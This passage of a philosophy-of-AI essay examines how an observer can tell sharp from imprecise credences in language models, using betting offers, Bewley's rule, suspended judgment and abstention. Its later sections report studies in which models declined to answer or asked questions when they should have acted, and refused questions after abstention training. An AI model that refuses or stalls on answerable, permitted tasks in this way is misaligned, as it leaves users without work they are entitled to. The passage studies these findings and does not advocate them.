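Repeated sampling also shows how large a difference between reported probabilities must be to exceed noise. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* compares the average of five probabilities a model gives when it has only the evidence with a single probability it gives when it must also make a decision. If single reports of both kinds have a standard deviation of 0.1, the two figures will differ by almost 0.09 on average even if the payoffs don't affect the model's belief. The paper therefore measures this noise and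 counts only the distortion beyond it.

Repeating the same kind of offer cannot correct a steady bias. If a tendency to say yes adds 1 to the AI's log odds of buying at every price in the ticket example, its credence is about 0.42, but the estimate would still be 0.47 after a million more offers to buy. Asking the AI to sell could expose this tendency, because saying yes would then push the estimate in the opposite direction. Manski likewise argues that solving identification problems generally requires better data rather than more data.

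In the logit model, doubling both the costs and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged, as Yamin and colleagues note in their later work on models' values. Choice frequencies alone therefore cannot distinguish an AI that cares a great deal but chooses erratically from one that cares little and chooses carefully.

Even when enough data would eventually settle a question, a realistic amount may not help much. Helzner simulated agents that choose between uncertain options with some randomness, and tried to recover their beliefs, their utilities and how reliably they maximised expected utility. Helzner recovered the reliability well, but not the beliefs or utilities, because a change in the beliefs could offset a change in the utilities. Adding choices with known chances, which do not depend on the agent's beliefs, makes the utilities identifiable in principle. But when Helzner compared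 designs with the same number of choices, including known-chance choices narrowed the utility estimates by less than 1%. The stated-chances test for Ana and Ben may therefore need far more questions than their clear answers suggest.

Ten thousand more bets on A and ten thousand more on B would still tell the observer only that the AI's credence in "A and B" is between 0.3 and 0.6. A single reliable answer to a bet on "A and B" at 0.45 would halve that range.

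## The interpreter's uncertainty and the AI's own imprecision

The AI that bought the rain ticket at 0.30 and sold it at 0.70 had a sharp credence, so the range between those prices described only the observer's ignorance. An AI whose credences range from 0.30 to 0.70 could make the same two trades, but then the range would describe the AI's own belief state. To tell the two AIs apart, the observer has to offer both sides of the bet at prices in between.

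### Four prices

Suppose an AI values money linearly and loses nothing by declining an offer. It is offered trades in a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. It buys the ticket at 0.30 but declines to buy at 0.40. It sells the ticket at 0.70, taking 0.70 now and paying 1 if it rains, but declines to sell at 0.60.

No sharp credence fits all four answers, because declining to buy at 0.40 requires a credence of at most 0.40 and declining to sell at 0.60 requires one of at least 0.60.

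Bewley's rule does fit the answers. If not trading is the status quo, the AI trades only when every probability function in its set favours the trade. Buying therefore depends on the lower probability of rain and selling on the upper probability.

| Offer | Answer | What follows on Bewley's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at 0.30 | Accepts | Lower probability is at least 0.30 |
| Buy at 0.40 | Declines | Lower probability is at most 0.40 |
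| Sell at 0.60 | Declines | Upper probability is at least 0.60 |
| Sell at 0.70 | Accepts | Upper probability is at most 0.70 |

The observer does not know exactly where the endpoints of the AI's credence range lie. The range might run from 0.40 to 0.60, from 0.30 to 0.70, or from 0.33 to 0.61. But the endpoints are at least 0.20 apart in every case, and that gap is imprecision in the AI's own credences rather than the observer's uncertainty about them.

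Asking more questions reduces the observer's uncertainty but doesn't change the gap between the AI's endpoints. Asking about five more well-chosen prices at each end would narrow down each endpoint to within about 0.003. If the AI bought at 0.35 and declined to sell at 0.65, the observer would learn that the gap is at least 0.25, a higher minimum than the earlier answers established.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a bet has expected value e for an agent with a sharp credence, the other side has expected value −e, so at least one side is always acceptable. An AI that won't buy at 0.40 or sell at 0.60 has even less reason to do either at 0.50, so it would refuse both sides there. Its refusals are therefore evidence of an imprecise credence only if trading is as easy as refusing, since a sharp credence of 0.5 and a cost of 0.15 per trade would produce the same four answers.

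An AI might also be ignorant of its own credence. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, gives two reasons why someone might be unable to state a precise number. They may have a sharp credence but poor access to it, as when they have five seconds to say how likely 1,000 tosses of a fair coin are to give exactly 425 heads. Or the credence itself may have no exact value. Lyon compares the first case to a marble, which has an exact mass even if our scales are poor. The second is like a cloud, which even perfect instruments could not give an exact mass because it has no exact edge.

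Levi insisted on the same distinction. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he writes that declining to give a determinate probability may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" about the evidence.

Choices help somewhat here. If a sharp credence of 0.5 drives an AI's choices directly, the AI will buy at 0.40 even if it would describe that credence badly. But an AI might consult its own rough estimate of its credence and trade only when every value in the estimated range favours trading. Its refusals would then look like those of an AI with imprecise credences.

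Carr (2019) defends sharp credences in another way, by adding uncertainty about what one ought to believe. An AI could have a credence of 0.5 in rain while being unsure whether its evidence supports 0.5. That uncertainty alone doesn't explain the refusals, because buying at 0.40 still has a positive expected value for an AI whose credence is 0.5.

### When all the evidence is in

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about the AI's credences for the observer to discover. But even an observer who knew every choice the AI would ever make might find several interpretations equally good.

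In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how those facts fix what Karl believes, wants and means. A good interpretation has to meet several constraints. For example, it should make Karl's behaviour reasonable given his beliefs and desires, and give him roughly the beliefs his experience supports.

Suppose two interpretations meet all the constraints equally well, and one gives Karl a credence of 0.4 in rain while the other gives him 0.6. On an interpretationist view, nothing further could make one of them correct. One might conclude that Karl's belief state is the set containing both credences.

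Lewis would have resisted the example. He held that if two perfect interpretations ever disagreed about someone's beliefs or desires, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. This was more a conviction than an argument, and it applies only to perfect interpretations. Language models are inconsistent enough that probably no interpretation fits them perfectly, and several could tie for best fit.

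Even where there is a tie, the set of tied credences need not be a representor. An AI might buy the rain ticket at every price below 0.50 and sell it at every price above, never declining both sides of a bet except perhaps at 0.50. One interpretation gives it a credence of 0.5 and a constant value for money. Another gives it a credence of 0.25 and makes money three times as valuable to it when it rains. As with Dora earlier, no bet on rain could distinguish these interpretations.

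If we put 0.25 and 0.5 into a representor and applied Bewley's rule, assuming money is worth the same in all weather, we would predict that the AI declines to buy at 0.40, but in fact it buys. We can avoid this false prediction by pairing each credence with its own utility function, but then both pairs imply the same choice on every bet, so no choice reveals the indeterminacy.

This lets the interpretationist distinguish the cases. When sharp interpretations tie, each one explains all the AI's choices. In the four-price record, no sharp credence explains both refusals, at least if trading is free and money has a constant value. An interpretationist can therefore accept that some facts about an AI's credences are indeterminate without treating every tie as the kind of imprecision that leads to refusals.

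An interpreter could also try to break the ties with a standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. Wilder, a computer scientist who studies whether language models have beliefs, argues that interpreters need such a standard because strange enough beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. The standard might favour treating the prize money as equally valuable in every state, which would mislead an interpreter whose AI valued it more in some states than in others.

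Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* attributes the indeterminacy to vagueness in the word "credence". She compares credence to a resting heart rate. Someone's heart beats at slightly different rates when they lie down in a cool room and when they sit in a warm one, and nothing settles which of these is the resting rate, but it is definitely between 20 and 200 beats a minute. Mahtani applies supervaluationism, a standard theory of vagueness on which a statement is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Each way of making "credence" precise gives a person one number, so it is definitely true that they have a sharp credence, although no particular number is definitely theirs.

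Comparing AIs is easier if their credences are imprecise because "credence" can be made precise in different ways. Suppose these ways give one AI credences in rain from 0.30 to 0.60, and each gives a second AI a credence 0.01 lower than the first's. The first AI is then definitely more confident of rain, even though the two ranges overlap almost completely. Representing each AI by a set of credence functions (a representor) does not settle which is more confident, because nothing pairs the functions in one set with those in the other.

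But the four-price record looks less reasonable on Mahtani's account than under Bewley's rule. If the AI ought to maximise expected utility, at least one of its two refusals was a mistake on every way of making its credence precise. With a credence of 0.35 it should have sold at 0.60, with 0.65 it should have bought at 0.40, and with 0.50 it should have done both. Mahtani's account therefore needs its own decision rule to count both refusals as reasonable.

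### Endpoints without exact values

Bewley's theorem gives the AI's range exact endpoints, and five more questions at each end would seem to bring the observer close to them. Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, doubts that such endpoints exist. Her example is the proposition that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. No exact number seems to be your credence in it. But a range would need an upper end, and putting that at 0.0001 seems just as arbitrary as putting it at 0.00009 or 0.000121.

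Philosophers of vagueness know this problem well. There is no exact height at which people become tall, and adding a category of borderline cases creates a new sharp line between people who are definitely tall and people who are borderline. Rinard argues that further categories, or degrees of truth, only move the line again. She concludes that you cannot sort every number into those that definitely exceed your confidence and those that do not.

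Rinard instead uses intervals as partial descriptions. The interval from 0.30 to 0.70 accurately describes an AI's attitude to rain if the AI is definitely more confident of rain than of anything to which it gives a credence below 0.30, and definitely less confident of rain than of anything to which it gives a credence above 0.70. Any interval that contains this one is then accurate too. Some narrower intervals may also be accurate, but there need not be a narrowest accurate one.

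These descriptions give only the ends of the interval. The interval from 0.30 to 0.70 accurately describes the AI in the four-price record, but it would also accurately describe an AI with a sharp credence of 0.5. The two refusals revealed that the AI in the record has no sharp credence, so an observer who reports the interval would have to add this.

To look for the endpoint, an observer could offer the ticket at 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and so on until the AI stops buying, but a definite switch in the AI's answers does not imply a definite boundary in its beliefs. Rinard calls a series of questions like this a forced march. Someone who can give a non-committal reply can stop saying "yes" at any point without implying that the truth changes there.

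The blur is easy to see in language models because their answers usually involve some randomness. A model's chance of buying might fall gradually from 99% at a price of 0.30 to 1% at 0.40. However precisely the observer measured this curve, they would still have to decide whether the lower probability is where it crosses 95% or 50%.

Rinard acknowledges that her view requires giving up classical logic, including the principle that every statement is either true or not true. Probability theory normally assumes classical logic, so this is a large concession to make just to avoid false precision.

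Lyon's simpler answer is that a representor is an imperfect model of a vague state, and can be a good model without being exactly right. Lyon quotes the philosopher David Christensen's comparison with Lake Champlain, which a map may show as stretching between two exact latitudes. The lake has no exact southernmost point, but the two latitudes still describe it far better than a single latitude in the middle would. The encyclopedia similarly recommends using a model no more complex than the purpose requires. For example, one can ignore the moon when calculating where a cannonball will land, but not when predicting the tides.

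Lyon holds that vague evidence can make credences vague. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in an unknown proportion. A credence range from 0 to 0.7 seems right for drawing a blue ball. If someone says instead that "about 30" are black, no exact upper limit seems right. Much of what people learn from others, and most of what language models learn, comes in similarly vague words.

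Lyon also proposes a fuzzy version of the representor, in which probability functions belong to the set to different degrees. For the credence that it will rain, Lyon draws a smooth curve that peaks at 0.8 and falls off on both sides. This avoids a sharp cutoff between 0.69 and 0.70, but Lyon admits that the curve is more exact than anyone's beliefs.

Lyon tested whether ranges carry information that single numbers lack. In the experiment, 350 Americans gave a best guess and a lower and upper probability for each of 30 future events. Giving more weight to the guesses of people with narrower ranges reduced the squared error of the group's forecasts by 7.6% on average, compared with weighting everyone equally. Replacing the best guesses with the midpoints of the ranges gave a smaller improvement, 4.8%. So the ranges and the best guesses each contributed information. But people with sharp credences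 could have produced the same result by giving narrow ranges when they knew their evidence was good.

Rinard (2013) argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that taking the set literally also causes trouble with learning. Suppose an AI starts with a set of credences covering every value from 0 to 1 that all the marbles in an urn are green, and the only alternative is that half of them are. It draws ten green marbles, putting each one back. A credence function that began at 0.001 rises to about 0.51, but one that began at a millionth reaches only about 0.001, and one that began at 0 doesn't move. The AI's credences therefore still run from 0 to 1, and they would even after a thousand green marbles.

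If an AI declined every bet on the urn at first and bought at 0.90 after ten green marbles, this model would therefore be wrong about it. Lyon attributes the error to the starting set, which runs from 0 to 1, arguing that an agent with no evidence should have no credence at all.

### One number for sixteen prompts

If an AI's credences are imprecise, a single number might predict its behaviour badly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

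For each case, 16 separate prompts asked about the same uncertain event. One asked for a numerical probability, and two asked for a judgment in one of five categories, such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these simply asked what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. Four offered bets that gained 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the event was true and lost 1 point otherwise. An agent that maximises its expected points should accept these bets if its credence is above 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5% respectively. Another four gave these percentages directly as thresholds for acting, and the last four implied the same thresholds through the penalties they set for the two kinds of error.

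Smolin and Wilder assumed that each model had one hidden number z per case, between 0 and 1, and that every answer depended on z with some randomness. They also assumed that the average stated probability equaled z, and that for each yes-or-no decision, the log odds of "yes" rose linearly with the log odds of z. They fitted these lines on some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgments to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the judgments.

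The predictions for the most capable models ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, and predictability generally rose with capability.

The strongest models also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder fitted the lines without one way of framing the decision, or without one whole domain. For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

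Smolin and Wilder then represented each model with two hidden numbers per case instead of one. They predicted each answer from the other 15, for all 27 combinations of model and domain, and the results were nearly identical to those with one number. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that one number per case is enough to predict what the models do in these settings.

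### What bets on one side leave out

An AI with imprecise credences could also have passed this test. The prompts asked the AI to accept or decline bets on the event, but never offered bets against it. Suppose its credences that a patient is ill run from 0.15 to 0.35. Under Bewley's rule, it accepts the bets with thresholds of 5% and 10% and declines those with thresholds of 20% and 33.3%. An AI with a sharp credence of 0.15 does the same. The upper probability doesn't affect any of the four choices, so including it would not improve predictions of them.

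The stated probability is a partial check. If the AI with the range reports the midpoint, 0.25, it will decline the 20% bet although its report is above 20%, so its betting threshold will look too high relative to its reports. Smolin and Wilder often found betting thresholds that were too high in the weaker models, although they note that risk aversion could also explain this. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they show, the thresholds were close to the stated ones.

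This is some evidence against wide ranges in the strongest models. If such a model had a wide range and followed Bewley's rule, it would have to report something near its lower probability when asked for a number. A model with a wide range could instead follow a more permissive rule, such as maximality, and use a best guess to choose among the permissible options. Its credences would then look sharp on every prompt in the study.

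In the test with two hidden numbers, the second number did not improve the predictions. This is a little more evidence against the possibility that the bets tracked the lower probability, the other answers tracked the midpoint, and the width of the range varied a lot between cases. But one number would still be enough if the ranges were usually about equally wide, or if every answer depended on the same end of the range.

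A better test would also offer the other side of each bet. At the 20% threshold, this would mean losing 4 points if the patient is ill and gaining 1 point if not. An AI with a sharp credence should accept at least one side, whereas under Bewley's rule an AI with credences from 0.15 to 0.35 declines both. A model with two hidden numbers, one for each end of the range, could then use each number to predict a different set of answers.

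The two offers should come after the same reasoning, because a model can reach different credences in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. Probabilities also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same passage.

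The four-price record could arise in this way without any imprecise credence. In one conversation, an AI reasons its way to a credence of 0.35, buys at 0.30 and declines to buy at 0.40. In another, it arrives at 0.65, sells at 0.70 and declines to sell at 0.60. An observer who pooled the answers would find a gap of at least 0.20 that was in neither conversation. To avoid this, the observer can let the AI reason once, copy the conversation at that point, and make each of the four offers in a separate copy.

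## Refusals and abstentions as evidence of suspended judgment

When an AI turns down both sides of a bet, the observer at least knows what it turned down. Most refusals are much less informative. A chatbot that says it can't answer a question may be uncertain, or it may be following a rule about what to discuss.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on how language models decline to answer. In its framework, a system refuses outright if the question has no answer, if the model has no confidence in its response, or if answering would conflict with human values. Any one of these reasons is enough, so a refusal alone doesn't show which one applied. Wen and colleagues call all such refusals abstentions, but the word is more useful in a narrower sense, for declining because the answer is uncertain or unknown.

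An interpreter needs to separate at least five causes, which should respond to different changes.

| Cause of the refusal | Example | What should produce an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | The model declines anything that looks like gambling | The same odds in an insurance decision |
| Low confidence | The model can't recall who won an obscure election | More evidence, or a smaller penalty for mistakes |
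| Defective question | Someone asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize | A corrected question |
| Unranked options | The model can't compare literacy with longer lives | A large enough improvement to one option |
| Habit of declining | The model asks for a detail that makes no difference | Different instructions about how to reply |

The wording of a refusal is weak evidence of its cause, because training can change the wording. Wen and colleagues describe a method in which researchers replace a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and train the model on the edited answers. This makes models better at abstaining, but other researchers found that it can also make them refuse questions they should answer.

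### Suspended judgment

Even a sincere "I don't know" doesn't show what attitude the speaker has to the question. Suspended judgment is a neutral attitude to a question, and Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that it takes more than lacking a belief either way. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgment about it, because they couldn't have understood the question.

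Thinking about a question isn't enough to suspend judgment on it either. Friedman imagines two readers who wonder whether Friedman's mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in 1970. The first quickly realises that they have no idea, and suspends judgment. The second has barely started thinking when the plumber calls, and they drop the question. Neither reader has a belief about the matter, but only the first has taken a neutral attitude to it. Friedman concludes that suspending judgment requires an attitude that represents one's own indecision. An AI agent that runs out of time halfway through its reasoning and returns no answer is like the second reader.

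The philosopher Scott Sturgeon identifies suspended judgment with a wide enough range of confidence. In his example, someone with almost no evidence about whether there is a foul-smelling vinegar factory in Slough suspends judgment and has no reason to settle on an exact credence.

Sturgeon treats confidence as a mixture of attraction to a proposition, repulsion from it and neutrality. If someone's confidence runs from l to u, attraction makes up a share l of the mixture, repulsion 1 − u and neutrality u − l. Friedman (2022), in *Committed neutrality in the rational mind*, takes the proposal to be that a person suspends judgment when neutrality has the largest share, which means that

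u − l > l and u − l > 1 − u.

A range from 0.40 to 0.60 fails this test, because neutrality's share is 0.2 and the other two shares are 0.4 each. A range from 0.30 to 0.70 passes, with 0.4 for neutrality and 0.3 for each of the others. In general, a range centred on 0.5 must be wider than 1/3 to pass. The four-price record fits both ranges, so on this account we can't tell from it whether the AI has suspended judgment about rain.

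Friedman objects that on this view nobody suspends judgment by having a sharp credence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads, yet this seems to be a clear case of suspended judgment about how it will land. The same goes for someone who holds a ticket in a fair lottery and knows how many tickets there are.

Suspended judgment may not be a middling sharp credence. del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence*, rejects one of Friedman's arguments against counting every sharp credence strictly between 0 and 1 as suspended judgment, but agrees that no account based on sharp credences is plausible. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues for representing suspended judgment with imprecise credences, using a proposition that is true if and only if your credence in it is below 0.5. If your credence is 0.3,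 the proposition is true, and since you know how it works, you should be certain that it is true. If your credence is 0.7, you should be certain that it is false. No sharp credence is stable, so Bowen thinks you should suspend judgment.

Bowen's case makes it plausible that suspended judgment is sometimes imprecise, but the coin suggests that it isn't always. So even if an interpreter could show that an AI's refusal expressed suspended judgment, this would not show that its credences were imprecise. Imprecise credences don't always amount to suspended judgment either. If you know only that the chance of rain is between 80% and 90%, your credence may be imprecise, but you are not neutral about whether it will rain.

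### Abstaining about one's own answer

Engineers have long built classifiers that can decline to classify. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) asks whether these systems suspend judgment, using the example of a program that names the breed of dog in a picture. The program might abstain because the picture is an outlier, such as a photo of a cat, or because it is ambiguous, with some features of a husky and some of a retriever.

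Schuster's main distinction concerns how engineers add the option to abstain. In what Schuster calls an attached system, a separate component does the abstaining. Typically, the classifier first picks a dog breed, say husky, just as it would if it couldn't abstain. The other component then withholds this answer unless the classifier's certainty is above a threshold. Schuster argues that this isn't suspended judgment about the breed, because the system has already answered "Which breed is this?" and its abstention answers a different question, "Is this answer certain enough?"

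In a merged system, abstaining is one of the outputs the classifier learns to produce. Engineers can label some training pictures "abstain", but Schuster thinks this makes abstention just another answer. They can instead leave the labels alone and change the penalties, for example 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for abstaining. In one experiment, researchers scrambled the labels on all the monkey pictures in a training set, and the system learned to abstain when it saw monkeys, although nobody had labelled any picture "abstain". Schuster thinks systems like this come closest to suspending judgment, because the abstention responds directly to the question about the picture.

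Some philosophers take suspended judgment to include a belief about one's own evidence, so one might object that checking one's certainty looks similar. Schuster replies that suspension must begin with indecision, whereas an attached system has already picked an answer. It is also unclear whether the component that checks the answer is assessing its own evidence or another system's.

Refusals alone can't reveal this difference. With the penalties above, a merged system does best to abstain whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 0.8. An attached system with the same probabilities and a threshold of 0.8 would abstain on the same pictures. Both systems can abstain even when their probabilities are sharp.

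### The penalty for a wrong answer

The threshold of 0.8 is an instance of a general rule. Suppose an AI gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −L for a wrong answer. If its credence in its best answer is p, the expected value of answering is

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L,

which is above zero only if p is above L/(1 + L). An AI with a sharp credence of 0.7 should therefore answer if a mistake costs 1, since the threshold is then 0.5, and decline if a mistake costs 4, since the threshold is then 0.8.

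This affects how we interpret comparisons between models. Suppose we take the questions a model can't answer correctly and measure its guessing rate, the share on which it guesses instead of declining.

A lower guessing rate wouldn't show that a model's credences are less precise. For example, three models could have identical, well-calibrated sharp credences of 0.3 in their best answers to each of 100 questions and 0.7 in their best answers to each of another 100. A model with an answering threshold of 0.2 answers everything and gets 100 questions wrong, so its guessing rate is 100%. A model with a threshold of 0.5 answers only the second hundred, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 100, so its rate is 30/130, or 23%. A model with a threshold of 0.8 declines everything, so its rate is zero. Training that penalised wrong answers more heavily could produce a similar difference between real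 models.

Varying L, the penalty for a wrong answer, shows where an AI starts to decline but not whether its credence is sharp. Suppose an AI's credences in "yes" range from 0.6 to 0.9 and it follows Γ-maximin, so it judges each option by its lowest expected value. The lowest expected value of answering "yes" is 0.6 − 0.4L, which is also the expected value for an AI with a sharp credence of 0.6. Both AIs answer if L is below 1.5 and decline if it is higher.

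In the table, each AI may only give the answer at the top of the column or decline. To tell the AIs apart, we also need to let them bet on "no".

| Credence in "yes" | Answers "yes" if L is below | Answers "no" if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| From 0.6 to 0.9, with Γ-maximin | 1.5 | 0.11 |

We can convert these switching points back into probabilities with L/(1 + L). For the AI with the sharp credence, the probabilities are 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", which add up to 1. For the other AI, they are 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7. The 0.3 shortfall from 1 is the width of its range.

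### A sharp credence with a cost of acting

Testing both buying and selling still doesn't rule out every sharp credence. The AI in the four-price record bought the rain ticket at 0.30 and sold it at 0.70, but declined to buy at 0.40 or sell at 0.60. If it has a credence of 0.5, it expects to gain 0.20 from each trade it made and would have expected to gain 0.10 from each trade it declined. Any cost of trading between 0.10 and 0.20 therefore explains the record. Any other credence from 0.45 to 0.55 also fits, given a suitable cost.

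For an AI agent, the cost might come from the extra steps needed to place an order, or from training that makes it wary of acting without permission. An agent with a credence of p and a cost of c refuses the same trades as one that follows Bewley's rule with credences from p − c to p + c.

Paying the AI to trade would not distinguish between these explanations. A bonus of 0.15 per trade might cancel the cost, but it would also make buying at 0.40 worthwhile for an AI whose lower probability of rain is 0.35.

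It would be better if declining took as much effort as trading. For example, the AI could have to fill in the same form whether it trades or keeps what it has. An AI with a sharp credence of 0.5 should then buy at 0.40, whereas an AI with credences from 0.35 to 0.65 that follows Bewley's rule should still decline, as long as not trading remains the status quo.

If the cost of trading is fixed, raising the stakes also helps distinguish the two AIs. Suppose the ticket pays 10 and is priced at 4. The AI with the sharp credence expects to gain 1, far more than the cost of trading, so it buys. The AI with the range still declines, because it would lose 0.5 on average at its lower probability.

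But some reasons to decline a bet grow with the stakes. For an AI that has a credence of 0.5 and counts losses twice as heavily as gains, buying at 0.40 is worth 0.5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.10, so it declines. Buying at 0.30 is worth 0.05, so it accepts. Selling works the same way, so this AI produces the four-price record too, and multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change its choices.

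The most useful check is to offer the same four trades in a wheel ticket with a stated 50% chance of paying. An AI that dislikes trading, counts losses double or follows a policy against gambling should again decline to buy at 0.40 or sell at 0.60. An AI whose refusals come from imprecise credences about rain should accept both trades.

This comparison can also separate a fixed cost from imprecision when an AI has both. If it refuses to trade the wheel ticket at prices between 0.40 and 0.60, its cost is 0.10. If it also refuses to trade the rain ticket between 0.30 and 0.70, removing 0.10 from each end of that range shows that its credences in rain run from 0.40 to 0.60.

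### How models use the option to decline

Experiments on language models rarely include such controls, but they show how much a model's willingness to decline depends on the test. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model GPT-OSS-120B did far worse when the preferences in a prompt left a question open than when they settled a matching question.

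The four models usually made an assumption instead of saying that the answer was undetermined. When neither of two bundles of goods was better item by item, all four nearly always favoured the bundle with the highest-ranked single item, even if that bundle contained only one item and the other contained 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

Some models also made the opposite mistake. To find out whether someone prefers a to b, a model may have to link several stated comparisons into a chain. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and declare the two options incomparable when a chain existed. Offering the response "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini recognise real gaps, but led Claude to choose that response even when the question had an answer.

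Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, found a similar pattern in newer models. In one type of task, a group is choosing an apartment and one comparison between preferences is missing. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should choose it; otherwise it should ask. Other tasks left out the group's objective or imposed constraints that might be impossible to satisfy. GPT-6-Astra made 321 errors in 4,320 tasks, and 303 of them were in the half where it should have acted, an error rate of 14% compared with less than 1% in the other half. Claude-5-Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors in tasks where it should have acted.

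GPT-6-Astra's decisions about when to act depended partly on the instructions. Li and colleagues tested it on pairs of similar tasks, one that called for action and one that called for a question or a change to the constraints. When they spelled out what a reply had to contain, the share of pairs in which the model made both decisions correctly rose from 77% to 98%. The tasks were the same, so a change in the model's preferences or credences would be a strange explanation for the improvement.

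Other experiments examine models' own preferences. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority. The models could also answer "Equal" or "Depends", and the share of these neutral replies ranged from 48% to 100% across models. The models also faced 3,000 concrete dilemmas, in which the Llama models mostly picked a side but small Mistral models almost never did.

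Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of values in the abstract with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. When they allowed neutral replies only to the abstract questions, the rankings agreed much more closely than under forced choice. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they also allowed neutral replies in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained.

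This is good evidence that forced choice hides weak or missing preferences, but not that the models have imprecise credences. The questions are about what matters more, so any gap in preference could come from the models' values alone. The "Depends" option also combined "it depends" with "cannot decide". A model that could rank any two fully described cases might still say that whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the case. Separating these two replies and filling in the missing details would show how many neutral answers reflect a real gap in preference.

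High completeness scores in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* don't rule out suspended judgment because, as noted earlier, they may show only that a model answers with one of the options offered. When the models had to choose between two investments, most of the twelve scored close to 1, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.964, but Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758. The index lowers the score for any first token that isn't one of the options, including a formatting mark, so Llama's score doesn't mean that it left a quarter of the investments unranked.

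Qwen3-8B's results show how much the available answers matter. The model scored 1.000 on the completeness index, where it could choose only "A" or "B". When Mahajan and colleagues asked it about abstract values and offered "Depends" as an answer, it chose "Depends" most of the time. The two tests covered different subjects, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither rate of declining to choose is a fixed trait of the model.

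### An agent that declines everything

An AI might decline every bet at every price. If it follows Bewley's rule, this might be because its credences in everything uncertain range from 0 to 1, so it never accepts a bet it could lose. But the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. Even if he is nearly certain that it will rain, no bet tempts him, because he doesn't care about the prize or anything else. They use the monk to argue that credences can't simply consist in preferences.

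A record of refusals alone can't show that there is an attitude behind them, because something with no attitudes would also accept no bets. The philosopher McGrath points out that a rock, for example, has no beliefs but isn't neutral about anything either.

Offering a free payment helps to distinguish these cases. An AI whose credence in rain spans the whole interval from 0 to 1 should still accept a payment that it gets whether or not it rains, because accepting is better on every probability function. The monk has no reason to accept it. So if an AI turns down free gains that it understands, its refusals to bet are no evidence about its credences.

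*Betting against the Zen Monk* (Elliott 2019) defends accounts that tie credence to preference. Many philosophers think these accounts are refuted by cases like the monk, who has beliefs but no preferences. Elliott starts from Ramsey's idea that the degree of a belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. Someone who holds this view can say that being prepared to act is a disposition, which may never show itself. A monk who expects rain, for example, would take an umbrella if he came to care about staying dry. But we then have to know what the monk would do with preferences he doesn't have, and acquiring them might change his beliefs too.

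We can try to test this with a language model by asking it to trade for a client who wants as much money as possible, and offering it both the rain ticket and the wheel ticket. If it now buys the rain ticket at 0.49 and sells it at 0.51, its earlier refusals probably came from indifference to the prize or a reluctance to bet for itself. If it trades the wheel ticket at those prices but still refuses to buy or sell the rain ticket, imprecise credences become a much better explanation. The model might still be acting on what it thinks a cautious adviser would believe, so we should instruct it to use its own judgment about the rain.

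## Inconsistent choices: noise, several orderings or imprecision

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Some answers were inconsistent, which Mazeika and colleagues treated as noise around a single utility for each outcome. On this view, an AI that picks A over B, B over C and C over A has one ordering and made at least one error.

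Later work tests this claim. The AI might instead follow different orderings on different occasions, or it might have no ranking of the three options and pick arbitrarily, as an AI with imprecise credences could.

### One noisy utility

In the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, the utility of each option varies from choice to choice around an average μ, with a spread σ. The AI picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. Its chance of picking x over y is therefore

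Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is one half if the two averages are equal, and it approaches 1 as x pulls ahead.

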